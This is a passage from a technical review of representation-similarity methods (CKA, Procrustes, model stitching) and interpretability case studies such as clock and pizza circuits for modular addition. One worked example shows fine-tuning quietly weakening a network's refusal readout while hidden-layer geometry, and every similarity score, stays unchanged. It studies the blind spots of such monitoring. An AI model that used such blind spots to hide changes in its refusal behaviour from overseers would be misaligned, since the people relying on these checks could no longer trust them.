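Real networks aren't linear, and nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear ones. Braun and colleagues therefore tested a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. After ordinary training, the similarity matrix showed clear groups corresponding to the ten digits.

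The researchers then selected 1,024 training images. The activations of 1,024 neurons on these images form a square grid of numbers that can be displayed as a picture. The researchers continued to optimise the network until this picture resembled two elephants, while keeping the predicted digit the same for every image in the training set.

This is a weaker result than it may appear, because preserving a classification is easier than preserving a function. The network's confidence in each digit could change, as could its answers on new images. But Braun and colleagues also used changes that leave the output exactly the same:

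- multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
- adding neurons whose outgoing weights are all zero
- duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- changing weights in directions that never occur in the input data, such as those from a pixel that is always blank.

Changes of this kind made it possible to give the network a similarity matrix unrelated to the digits. The second could appear in a checkpoint if training stops using a group of neurons but leaves their incoming weights unchanged. Those neurons would still respond to inputs and contribute to CKA, although no later layer would use their output.

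### Why trained networks may be better behaved

There are reasons to think that ordinary training avoids solutions like the one whose hidden states draw an elephant. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that task-specific representations might have. In the linear network, such representations don't improve performance on new data, which depends only on the product W₂W₁. Requiring tolerance of input noise doesn't favor them either, because it selects least-squares solutions without constraining their hidden layers.

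Noise in the weights is different. Suppose each weight in the copying network is off by a small random amount with variance σ². For the training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the expected error rises by approximately

(σ²/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²),

or 2σ² for the original network and 11σ² for the one altered by Q. In general, when the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the solutions that suffer least are exactly the minimum representation-norm ones. The MNIST networks behaved similarly. Rescaled neurons, unused neurons and duplicates all made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, though duplicates did so less because their errors partly averaged out. Changes to weights in unobserved input directions made no difference to this test, but did make the network more sensitive to noise in its inputs.

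Training itself adds noise to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each update from a few examples, so the weights keep jittering even after the average error has stopped falling. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) models this effect as a penalty on large gradients, added to the ordinary training loss. For a family of deep linear networks, it proves that in the solutions this penalty selects, any two layers in any two networks have the same similarity matrix up to overall scale, even if the networks differ in width and depth and receive different linear transformations of the same inputs. Almost all solutions that minimise the ordinary loss lack this property. An earlier paper, *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), reports such alignment in two linear networks trained separately on randomly transformed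 MNIST images.

The proof needs strong assumptions. The trainable layers must be linear, the network must reach an exact minimum of the penalised loss, and its remaining errors must not depend on the input, whereas real networks fit some inputs much better than others. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights during training, also favours a different balance between layers than the gradient penalty does.

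Even where the theorem holds, it gives little support to claims about mechanisms. If every layer aligns with every other, a researcher can't infer from a perfect score which step of the computation a layer performs.

### How far this applies to checkpoints

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) is closer to the case of checkpoints from one run. It starts from representational drift, a neuroscience term for neural activity that changes over time while performance stays the same. In one experiment the paper cites, the brain's responses to familiar smells changed gradually over days, although the smells remained identifiable.

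A linear network that has already learned to reproduce its inputs can keep changing as it continues training on one example at a time. If large weights are penalised, the network's possible solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden states. The randomness of SGD makes the weights fluctuate around this set of solutions, which briefly changes the lengths and angles of the hidden states but averages out to zero. It also makes the weights drift slowly along the set, which rotates all the hidden states together without changing their geometry. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) uses the same two-part description for learning rules beyond gradient descent.

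If language models drifted like this, a Procrustes map would undo nearly all of the drift, and CKA would stay close to 1. Frozen probes would still fail without the map. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that the representation of an input drifts more slowly the more often the network sees it, so a probe for a rare kind of prompt might stop working sooner than one for a common kind.

But results from Dingeto and from Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that drift isn't always a pure rotation. The linear analysis also assumes that the task is fixed and the network has already learned it. Neither assumption holds between an early and a late checkpoint of pretraining, or between a base model and a chat assistant.

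Robustness makes the geometry less likely to change while the function stays the same, but the function can still change without any change in the geometry. In the earlier example, the swapping and copying networks both have a total squared weight of 4 and are equally tolerant of noise in their weights. More generally, if the overall map of a minimum weight-norm solution has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the similarity matrix is XᵀVSVᵀX. This matrix doesn't depend on U, the factor that determines what the network does with the hidden variables at the output.

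The readout can also change gradually within a single run. Suppose fine-tuning adjusts only W₂ and uses only prompts on which the two hidden coordinates are equal. Every readout on the path

W₂(t) = (1 − t)[1 0; 0 1] + t[0 1; 1 0]

turns (1, 1) into (1, 1), so the training loss is the same for all of them. Weight decay even favours moving along the path. The squared size of W₂(t) is 2((1 − t)² + t²), which falls from 2 at t = 0 to 1 at t = ½. A network that began by refusing because of harm alone would end up giving equal weight to the harm and the phrase. On a harmful prompt without the phrase, its refusal output would fall from 1 to ½. The hidden layer would be identical at every checkpoint along the way, and no alignment score computed from it would register the change.

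### Small transformers trained on brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues found a mismatch between geometry and function in trained transformers two years before Braun and colleagues published their analysis. For their 2023 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, they trained two-layer models to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets. The brackets came in 20 types, and the training strings were at most ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

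In a known solution to the task, the first layer counts how deeply nested each position is, and the second layer's attention head finds the latest bracket at the current depth by comparing two sets of vectors, called keys and queries. In the trained models, this head generally attended to the right bracket. One would therefore expect models with similar keys and queries to make similar predictions.

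Friedman and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256. All eventually became almost perfect on new bracket patterns at depths seen in training. On more deeply nested strings, the CKA between the keys and queries of same-width models rose with width, while the share of closing brackets on which those models made the same prediction fell.

Kornblith and colleagues had already found that wider image classifiers have more similar representations, so the rise in CKA isn't surprising by itself. But here the models with the most similar keys and queries disagreed most on unfamiliar inputs. The widest models' accuracy on deep strings peaked early in training and then fell. Their CKA fell only slightly during training and stayed above that of the narrow models, though by the end the widest models agreed with one another least.

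These comparisons are between models trained from different seeds, so they don't measure how well an early checkpoint of one model aligns with a later one. They also include only three models per width, and Procrustes and projection-weighted CCA ranked the widths differently than CKA did.

Part of the mismatch may come from comparing the wrong component. Friedman and colleagues repeated the comparison on other parts of the network and found that the output of the second layer's MLP, a block that processes each position separately, followed changes in predictive agreement most closely. They suggest that this block may matter more than the attention head for explaining why the models' predictions differ. But they could identify it only because they already had the predictions to compare it with. Someone choosing a component in advance, based on the known algorithm, would have chosen the keys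 and queries.

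## Do networks with the same circular embeddings add numbers in the same way?

Modular addition is a more direct test than bracket matching of whether shared geometry implies a shared mechanism, because it has two known algorithms that start from the same geometry and then calculate differently. Friedman and colleagues had only one known algorithm for matching brackets to compare their models with. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to give the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Sums wrap around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1.

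In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs and kept only the runs that reached 100% accuracy on the rest. Their two main examples are Model A, whose attention always weights both inputs equally, and Model B, which learns its attention in the ordinary way.

Each network learns an embedding for every number, which is the list of activations that represents the number as it enters the network. Both models arranged these embeddings in circles. On one circle, the number a sits at

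E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59,

where the whole number k is the circle's frequency and sets how far round the circle each step of 1 goes. On a scale where 1 means perfectly circular, both models scored about 0.998.

### Two ways to add on a circle

The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying components of one embedding by components of the other:

cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb = cos w(a + b)

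sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb = sin w(a + b)

The network then takes the dot product of this result with (cos wc, sin wc) for each candidate answer c. This gives the candidate's logit, its score before the network converts scores to probabilities:

clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c)).

The logit is largest when c is the correct sum. Nanda and colleagues had earlier described this algorithm in a network like Model B, in which attention can do the multiplication.

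The "pizza" algorithm averages the two embeddings instead. By the standard formulas for sums of cosines and sines,

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The average lies inside the circle. It points along half the required angle, or in the opposite direction if its cosine factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives the required angle in both cases, because the half-turn caused by a negative cosine becomes a full turn.

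A ReLU layer can double an angle approximately without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. The same formula with t − 45° in place of t gives an approximation to sin 2t. The length of the average carries through, so the final dot product gives

pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

On a 12-hour face with k = 1, each hour is 30°. The clock's strength is 1 for every pair, while the pizza's strength is the length of the average of the pair's two embeddings.

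| Sum | Angles | Average vector | After doubling | Pizza strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 90°, 120° | points to 105° | 210°, or 7 | cos 15° ≈ 0.97 |
| 1 + 8 | 30°, 240° | points to 315° | 630° = 270°, or 9 | cos 75° ≈ 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 | 90°, 270° | zero | no direction | 0 |

The absolute-value approximation gives 207° instead of 210° for the first sum, which is still nearest to 7. The points for 1 and 7 also average to zero, as do those for 2 and 8, so the pizza can't distinguish either sum from 3 + 9 at this frequency. For 3 + 9, the clock adds 90° and 270° to get 360°, which is 12. A weak signal makes the answer more vulnerable to errors elsewhere in the network, but it doesn't cause a mistake by itself, since multiplying every candidate's logit by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged.

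Comparing the embeddings would not show which algorithm a network uses. If a clock and a pizza each have one circle with k = 17, CKA is 1 and a rotation aligns the embeddings perfectly. If two clocks use k = 3 and k = 17, CKA is 0 and the best rotation leaves a squared error of 200%, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the 59 numbers. Both measures depend on the frequencies, so using them to judge whether the algorithms match would give the wrong answer in both cases.

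### How other circles repair the weak pairs

Since 59 is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on Model A's circles, but some pairs come close. Its main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For numbers that differ by 26, the pizza strength is only 0.03 on the frequency-17 circle but 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two, so the model can still get the answer from those two.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing everything from the embeddings except chosen circles. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and even with one circle its accuracy did not depend on that difference.

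Adding more ordinary pizzas would not be enough on the 12-hour face. The numbers 3 and 9 are opposite each other at every odd frequency, and even frequencies give 6 and 12 the same logit. Model A's embeddings contain a different kind of repair, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. It averages the inputs on a circle with twice the frequency, reverses the sign and compares the result with the candidates on the original circle. At twice the frequency, 3 and 9 both sit at 180°. Reversing their average gives 0°, the position of 12 on the original circle. In general this adds

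−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logit, which helps the correct answer most where the ordinary pizza is weakest.

These extra circles also remain visible after their contribution has shrunk. In a constant-attention network 600 epochs into training, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the fully trained Model A, removing all three lowered it only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network relies on the extra circles early and later prunes most of their influence. But accuracy is a coarse test of that explanation, since a circle could still affect the logits without changing which one is largest.

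### Two diagnostics

Zhong and colleagues defined two scores to classify many networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, measures whether the two inputs affect the output in the same way. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the logit fastest. This score is the cosine between the logit's gradients with respect to E_a and E_b, averaged over many choices of a, b and c.

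The pizza algorithm uses only the sum E_a + E_b, so the gradients with respect to E_a and E_b are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. Differentiating the clock formula gives gradients at angles w(c − b) and w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos w(a − b), which averages to 0 over all pairs (a, b).

Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. For each difference d, one finds the standard deviation of the correct logit among pairs with that difference. The score is

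average of these standard deviations / standard deviation over all pairs.

| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal pizza | 1 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.994 | 0.17 |
| Model B | 0.334 | 0.85 |
| Ideal clock | 0 | undefined |

The last entry is undefined because an ideal clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero. Model B's correct logits do vary, mainly with a + b when only one circle remains. Zhong and colleagues tentatively attribute this variation to an imperfect final step. A high distance irrelevance therefore shows that something other than the difference between the inputs accounts for most of the variation, but not that the network multiplies them.

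Zhong and colleagues then trained networks that blended constant and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks changed from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks changed at a higher share. But fully learned attention did not always produce a clock. After several tries, one such network of width 1,024 scored 0.995 on gradient symmetricity and 0.156 on distance irrelevance, which makes it a pizza. Another network with learned attention showed a pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually disappeared. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks had circular embeddings.

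Fitting the clock and pizza formulas to a network's logits is not a fully reliable way to tell the two algorithms apart. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial logits from each algorithm and found that the functions describing one explained 81% of the variance in the other's logits. It therefore measured how much adding the pizza functions improved a fit that already included the clock functions. Adding them improved the fit by 0.19 for artificial pizza logits but by at most 0.0012 for the paper's trained networks, which used p = 31.

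### Pizzas with clock-like outputs

Further work found that networks with constant attention can produce logits that look more like a clock's. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, first worked out how the neurons double the angle. Each neuron responds when the average vector points within 90° of some angle φ, and it raises the logits of candidates near the angle 2φ. With s as the direction of the average, a large set of neurons with evenly spread angles approximates the integral

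∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − wc)

over a full turn. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the estimated area under a curve. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the error at its four main frequencies was 3% to 5%.

The researchers then fitted both formulas to that network's logits. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%, even though the network had constant attention. When they kept only the part of the ReLU that computes an absolute value, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%.

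The discrepancy comes from weaker waves at double each neuron's main frequency. Yip and colleagues show that these add a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)), the same correction as an accompanying pizza. Suppose the correction has half the weight of the main signal. If u is the ordinary pizza strength, the total strength is then

u − ½(2u² − 1) = u − u² + ½,

which always lies between 0.5 and 0.75. For 3 + 9 it is 0.5 instead of 0. The network still averages its inputs and doubles the angle, but its outputs have lost most of the dependence on difference that would identify a pizza. The corrections appear to be common. Across 151 networks trained from different seeds, about 84% of neurons had their second-strongest wave at double the main frequency.

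### One template for both algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas carry out one more general procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine a number on a 12-hour face. For 3 + 4, the remainder on division by 3 is 0 + 1 = 1, which leaves 1, 4, 7 and 10 as possible answers. The remainder on division by 4 is 3 + 0 = 3, which leaves 3, 7 and 11, so the answer is 7, the only number in both sets.

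Sets like these, known as cosets, don't work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, runs of numbers that are neighbours on one of the network's circles. At frequency 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, so 3, 10, 17 and 24 form an approximate coset. A ReLU neuron tuned to this frequency is active only along part of the circle. Another frequency puts the numbers in a different order, and combining several frequencies singles out the answer.

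The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of p. McCracken and colleagues prove that, with probability at least ρ, m randomly chosen frequencies make the correct logit exceed every other by more than a fraction δ of its value, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 59, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. Trained networks with learned embeddings typically use three to seven.

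The main evidence comes from a test on networks with one to four layers, in which researchers fitted sine waves to the neurons and replaced the neurons' real inputs with the fitted waves. Accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, a wave in a plus a wave in b was enough for both kinds of transformer, while later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. When p was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

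This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it checks that the network still works when the proposed description replaces the real activations. But the description it supports is broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies their definition of activating on an approximate coset. Their theorem also models the output as a sum of clock logits, which omits the factor that distinguishes a pizza circuit. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features, so they keep the distinction but treat it as a difference of implementation.

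### A disc inside the clock

A second paper from an overlapping team goes further and disputes that trained networks contain two distinct circuits. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied the inputs to the first layer of ReLU neurons, grouping the neurons by frequency. In their model, each neuron receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

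where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group's activations depend only on E_a + E_b. Plotted for all pairs, they fill a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. If the phases are independent, the activations form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps a and b separate. Neither case gives the single circle of angle sums that an ideal clock would produce.

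The researchers downloaded a pizza network and a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the group of neurons they examined in each network, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance and the activations formed a disc. They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures and recorded the pair (a, b) that activated each neuron most. With either kind of attention, these pairs clustered where a = b, as expected if the phases are equal. The distance between the two distributions was 0.03, where 0 means identical. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side formed a torus, and their distribution was 0.17 to 0.20 away from each of the other two.

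An earlier abstract by the same team, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, concludes from geometric and topological equivalence that the circuits are "thus equivalent representations". The later paper makes the stronger claim that the architectures implement the same algorithm. The disc supports part of this claim, because geometry can rule out an algorithm by showing that information it needs is missing. If later layers receive only a disc at one frequency, they can't distinguish pairs with the same average, so an ideal clock is impossible at that frequency.

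But the disc doesn't determine how later layers use the information that remains, and the variance outside the disc may matter. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in networks with learned attention do carry a clock-like wave in a + b, which could be enough to improve answers on the pairs that a pizza handles badly. A disc alone also has trouble explaining Model B's results with one circle, since accuracy did not fall for any particular difference between a and b.

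The researchers recalculated Zhong's two diagnostics over every combination of a, b and c. The scores for the two kinds of attention overlapped on both diagnostics. Yet the distance between their distributions of gradient symmetricity was 0.78, not far below the 0.97 between learned attention and a network that only adds the embeddings. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the two attention types are very close under all metrics. One would also expect some overlap if learned attention sometimes produces a clock, sometimes a pizza and sometimes a mixture, as Zhong and colleagues had already reported.

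A torus can score like a clock on these diagnostics. Side-by-side networks scored high on distance irrelevance and low on gradient symmetricity, although their first layer keeps the inputs separate instead of computing their sum. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on distance irrelevance, which is evidence against a pizza but doesn't by itself establish a clock.

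### Which differences affect predictions

The evidence supports one broad template across these architectures and suggests that networks rarely or never learn an ideal clock in ordinary training. It doesn't show that all the networks use the same operations in the same proportions. They appear to share a mechanism if that only means combining several periodic clues, but they may not if it also includes how the network combines a with b at each frequency.

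Whether a network uses a clock or a pizza hardly matters for ordinary inputs, because every network in question gets nearly all of the 3,481 sums right. It also matters little whether a pizza doubles the angle with two absolute values or with dozens of neurons, provided the approximation is good. The way a network combines its inputs matters when something disturbs the network. If pruning left a pizza with only its circle at frequency 17, its answers would be least reliable for pairs of numbers that differ by about 26 or 33. A clock pruned in the same way would not be less reliable at particular differences. To predict which sums will fail, a researcher needs to know which frequencies remain in use and how strong any correction at double those frequencies is.

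The algorithms also give different results for embeddings that never occur in training, such as those a researcher might create by editing activations. For example, suppose the network is adding 3 + 4 on the 12-hour face, and the vector (0, 1) is added to the embedding of 3 and subtracted from the embedding of 4. The average stays the same, so the pizza algorithm still outputs 7. In the clock algorithm, the products change and the angle moves from 210° to 285°, halfway between 9 and 10.

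## Does joining two checkpoints through a fitted map show that they compute alike?

A similarity score never runs a network's later layers. Model stitching does, by feeding activations from one network, the sender, into the later layers of another, the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both networks.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer, keeping the sender's layers before the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
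3. Fit a simple map, usually linear with an added offset, from the sender's activations at the cut to the receiver's.
4. Run new inputs through the sender's early layers, the map and the receiver's later layers.
5. Compare the joined network's accuracy with the receiver's own.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method for image classifiers in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls the rise in error the stitching penalty. If the receiver alone gets 5% of test images wrong and the joined network gets 8% wrong, the penalty is 3 percentage points. Either checkpoint can be the sender, so each pair allows two stitches at a given layer, and one may succeed even if the other fails.

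### Why a stitch looks like stronger evidence

Stitching can detect a loss that barely changes CKA, such as the loss of the refusal variable, which turned into noise in the three-coordinate example. When the later checkpoint is the sender and the earlier one is the receiver, the joined network refuses at random no matter which map is used.

The fitted map can also ignore differences that don't matter to the receiver. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 random coordinates to a layer. This lowers CKA, but the map can discard the extra coordinates, so the joined network works as before.

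Bansal and colleagues also stitched together checkpoints from different points in the training of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They fed the outputs of the early layers from epochs 40, 80 and 160 into the later layers of the network from epoch 80. The joined networks did better the longer the early layers had trained. The researchers conclude that representations from the end of training remain compatible with those from earlier on. This wasn't guaranteed, since further training could have changed the representations too much for a simple map to compensate.

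A sufficiently powerful map could turn almost any activations into usable ones. To check for this, the researchers stitched untrained networks into trained ones. Performance dropped sharply, especially at later layers, so a good stitching result cannot be due to the map alone, though the map may still contribute to it.

### Fitting the activations or fitting the answers

How much the map can contribute depends on how researchers fit it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In direct matching, researchers fit the map M to the activations alone by minimising ‖AM − B‖, where A holds the sender's activations and B the receiver's for the same inputs. They run the joined network only afterwards, to test it. In task-loss matching, they train the map to reduce the error in the joined network's outputs.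 Bansal and colleagues used task-loss matching.

Direct matching and task-loss matching can give different results even when the sender and receiver compute the same score. Suppose both give harmful prompts a refusal score of +1 and harmless ones −1. Direct matching leaves the scores unchanged, while task-loss matching enlarges them. This is because a standard loss for a correctly classified prompt is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the size of the score, and this loss keeps falling as s grows. Multiplying the scores by 10 lowers it from 0.31 to 0.00005. The answers stay the same, but the receiver's later layers get values ten times larger than any they normally receive.

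Csiszárik and colleagues compared task-loss matching with direct matching on image classifiers that had the same design but different random seeds. In ResNet-20, task-loss matching preserved nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and even the worst stitch kept 80% of it. Direct matching did significantly worse. Its accuracy collapsed at several layers, though it worked fairly well at many others.

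Direct matching can fail even when the information is present. Suppose the sender computes the same ±1 score but with added noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of the receiver's score is half the sender's value, so harmful prompts average 0.5 after mapping. If a later layer triggers a refusal only above 0.6, about 58% of harmful prompts won't trigger one (assuming normally distributed noise). Task-loss matching could double the scores, which would reduce the failures to about 34%.

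The strictest version fits a Procrustes map to the activations and then freezes it. The map is a rotation, so it can't amplify a weak variable or discard an unhelpful one, and it is fitted without the correct answers. Success with this map is therefore better evidence of compatibility than success with a map trained on the answers. Csiszárik and colleagues found that, on later layers, it gave the same accuracy as an unrestricted linear map fitted by direct matching. Failure is harder to interpret, because two networks can use the same variables in different geometries, as the two versions of the copying network did.

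### Stitching distant layers

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a layer can stitch well to layers other than its counterpart, which suggests that the accuracy of a joined network does not measure how alike two layers are. They stitched all 256 ordered pairs of 16 small ResNets with 10 to 18 layers, cutting the networks at every combination of residual blocks (the repeated units of a ResNet). Accuracy was high whenever the sending network was cut at least as deep as the receiving network, relative to the length of each. Activations from near the end of one network could serve as input to layers near the start of another.

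Hernandez and colleagues suggest two explanations. Late layers may retain enough information about the image, or at least its class, for earlier layers to use. Or the map may be "hacking" the receiver by producing activations that the receiver would never normally encounter but that still lead to the right answer. They measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's normal ones. Maps trained on the answers usually landed further away than maps trained to match the activations, but the difference was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

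In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found clearer evidence of hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each receiving layer, they trained a detector to distinguish its normal activations from those produced by unrelated images, then applied the detector to the stitched activations.

With task-loss matching, the detector could usually separate stitched from normal activations almost perfectly (AUC close to 1), even though most of the joined networks were highly accurate. This happened even with some layers stitched to themselves, where the map started as the identity and could have stayed that way. With direct matching, only the joined networks that performed badly had abnormal-looking activations.

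Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether each method would rate the correct layer as most similar to a given layer. The correct layer is the given layer itself when a network is compared with itself, and the layer in the same position when two networks are compared.

| Method | Same network: ResNet / transformer | Different seeds: ResNet / transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% / 24% | 35% / 10% |
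| Direct matching, judged by accuracy | 100% / 100% | 66% / 12% |
| Direct matching, judged by distance | 100% / 100% | 93% / 25% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% / 100% | 19% / 18% |
| Linear CKA | 100% / 100% | 96% / 35% |

Random guessing would score 12.5% for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers. The test within a single network is easy for methods based on activations, because every layer matches itself exactly. Task-loss matching does badly because many distant layers stitch about as well as the right one, so tiny differences in accuracy can decide the ranking.

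An abnormal activation doesn't necessarily change the computation, since the detector may respond to differences that don't affect later layers. But when the activations are abnormal, good accuracy no longer shows that the receiver is working as it normally does. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful for detecting dissimilarity, because failing such a lenient test is informative. Even so, a failure may only mean that training didn't find a map that would have worked.

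### Colours, birdsong and random noise

A map may produce activations that look normal but carry the wrong information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained two networks to rely on different features. The sender classified images by background colour and ignored the handwritten digit, while the receiver classified the digit and ignored the colour. They fitted and tested the map on images in which each digit always had the same background colour. At every layer they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

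The sender might still have passed on some information about the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured patches and a receiver on greyscale digits, then fitted and tested the map using only the patches. The receiver alone got 99.0% of digits right. The joined network classified the patches with 100% accuracy at every layer, although they contained no digits.

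In the next experiment, the researchers replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one for each digit, and added noise to make thousands of variations of each. These clusters also stitched successfully into a digit classifier. The researchers then stitched similar clusters into a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, which had an accuracy of 76% on real photographs. With the clusters, accuracy was about 4% at the first two cuts, 97% at the third and 100% at the last three.

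Smith and colleagues think that well-separated clusters explain most of these results, and a little linear algebra shows why. Suppose a sender's ten cluster averages are linearly independent row vectors m₁, …, m₁₀, and the receiver's typical activations for the ten digits are t₁, …, t₁₀. Some matrix M then satisfies

mᵢM = tᵢ for every i.

The map sends the red cluster to the receiver's usual activations for 0, the green cluster to those for 1, and so on. The receiver's later layers then process these activations normally, but the link between colours and digits comes from the map.

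A fitted map can link activations wrongly as easily as correctly. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself and trained the map on shifted labels, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The joined network learned the shifted labels, especially when they stitched later layers. The map changed what each activation meant, even though both halves came from the same network.

More realistic networks gave mixed results. When the researchers stitched an ImageNet classifier into a network trained to recognise ten kinds of birdsong, the combined network classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes with only 15% accuracy at the first cut, but 88% just before the final layer. The birdsong network's accuracy on birdsong was 78%. When they stitched a network trained on images with misleading textures into an ordinary ImageNet classifier, accuracy never came close to the ordinary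 classifier's normal level.

Many of these experiments tested the receiver on a task it wasn't trained for, which Bansal and colleagues did not do. But the first experiment, with both colour and digit present, followed their procedure closely. All the classification experiments trained the map on the answers, so they don't show that direct matching would fail in the same way.

### Testing what the sender ignores

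Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, found that direct matching can fail in this way. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. The receiver had learned from the ordinary images. On images with the added pixels, all the stitching methods, including direct matching, gave high similarity scores at deep layers.

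They solve this by fitting the map on synthetic images. They make one for each training image, starting with random noise and adjusting the pixels until the sender's activations at the cut nearly match those for the original. They use the receiver's responses to these images as the map's targets, then test the joined network on ordinary data.

Suppose the sender recognises only colour. The synthetic counterpart of a red 7 may be a red patch with no 7 in it. A receiver that recognises digits won't respond to the patch as a 7, so the map can't learn to turn the sender's activation for red into the receiver's activation for 7. Fitting the map to the original labels would let it learn to do this, because the patch would still be labelled 7.

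With this change, similarity for the sender trained on coloured pixels quickly dropped to chance. The researchers also tested a sender trained on other photographs, using images with coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitching often used the pixels, and the new method greatly reduced this.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also propose a compromise between matching activations at the cut and matching final answers. Direct matching penalises every difference at the cut, even one that later layers would remove. Their method, called functional latent alignment, compares the joined network with the receiver at the cut and at every later layer before the output. It minimises the average of

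‖joined activations − normal activations‖ / ‖normal activations‖

across these layers. This made matching less strict but did not prevent the false matches on its own. The synthetic images did that, with any of the three methods that used the receiver's responses as targets. None of the three was best for every type of network. In transformers, matching the receiver's final outputs generally gave the highest similarity but also made more use of the unfamiliar pixels.

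A low score on this test is also ambiguous, because the synthetic images start as noise, and two networks may use the same features in photographs but react differently to such images. Similarity fell more sharply for a sender with a different random seed than for the receiver stitched to itself, even though the two networks had trained on the same data. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard for deciding which score is right, and they tested only image classifiers.

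### What a geometric match guarantees

There are also conditions under which close activations guarantee a successful stitch. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a bound that uses three quantities:

- R is the receiver's own average squared error on the task.
- E is the average squared distance between the receiver's normal activations and the sender's activations after the best linear map.
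- κ limits the sensitivity of the receiver's later layers, so that moving an activation by a distance δ changes the output by at most κδ.

Taking square roots of both sides of their result gives

√(joined error) ≤ √R + κ√E.

The root-mean-square difference between the mapped and normal activations is √E, so the outputs differ by at most κ√E. This difference adds to the error the receiver already makes.

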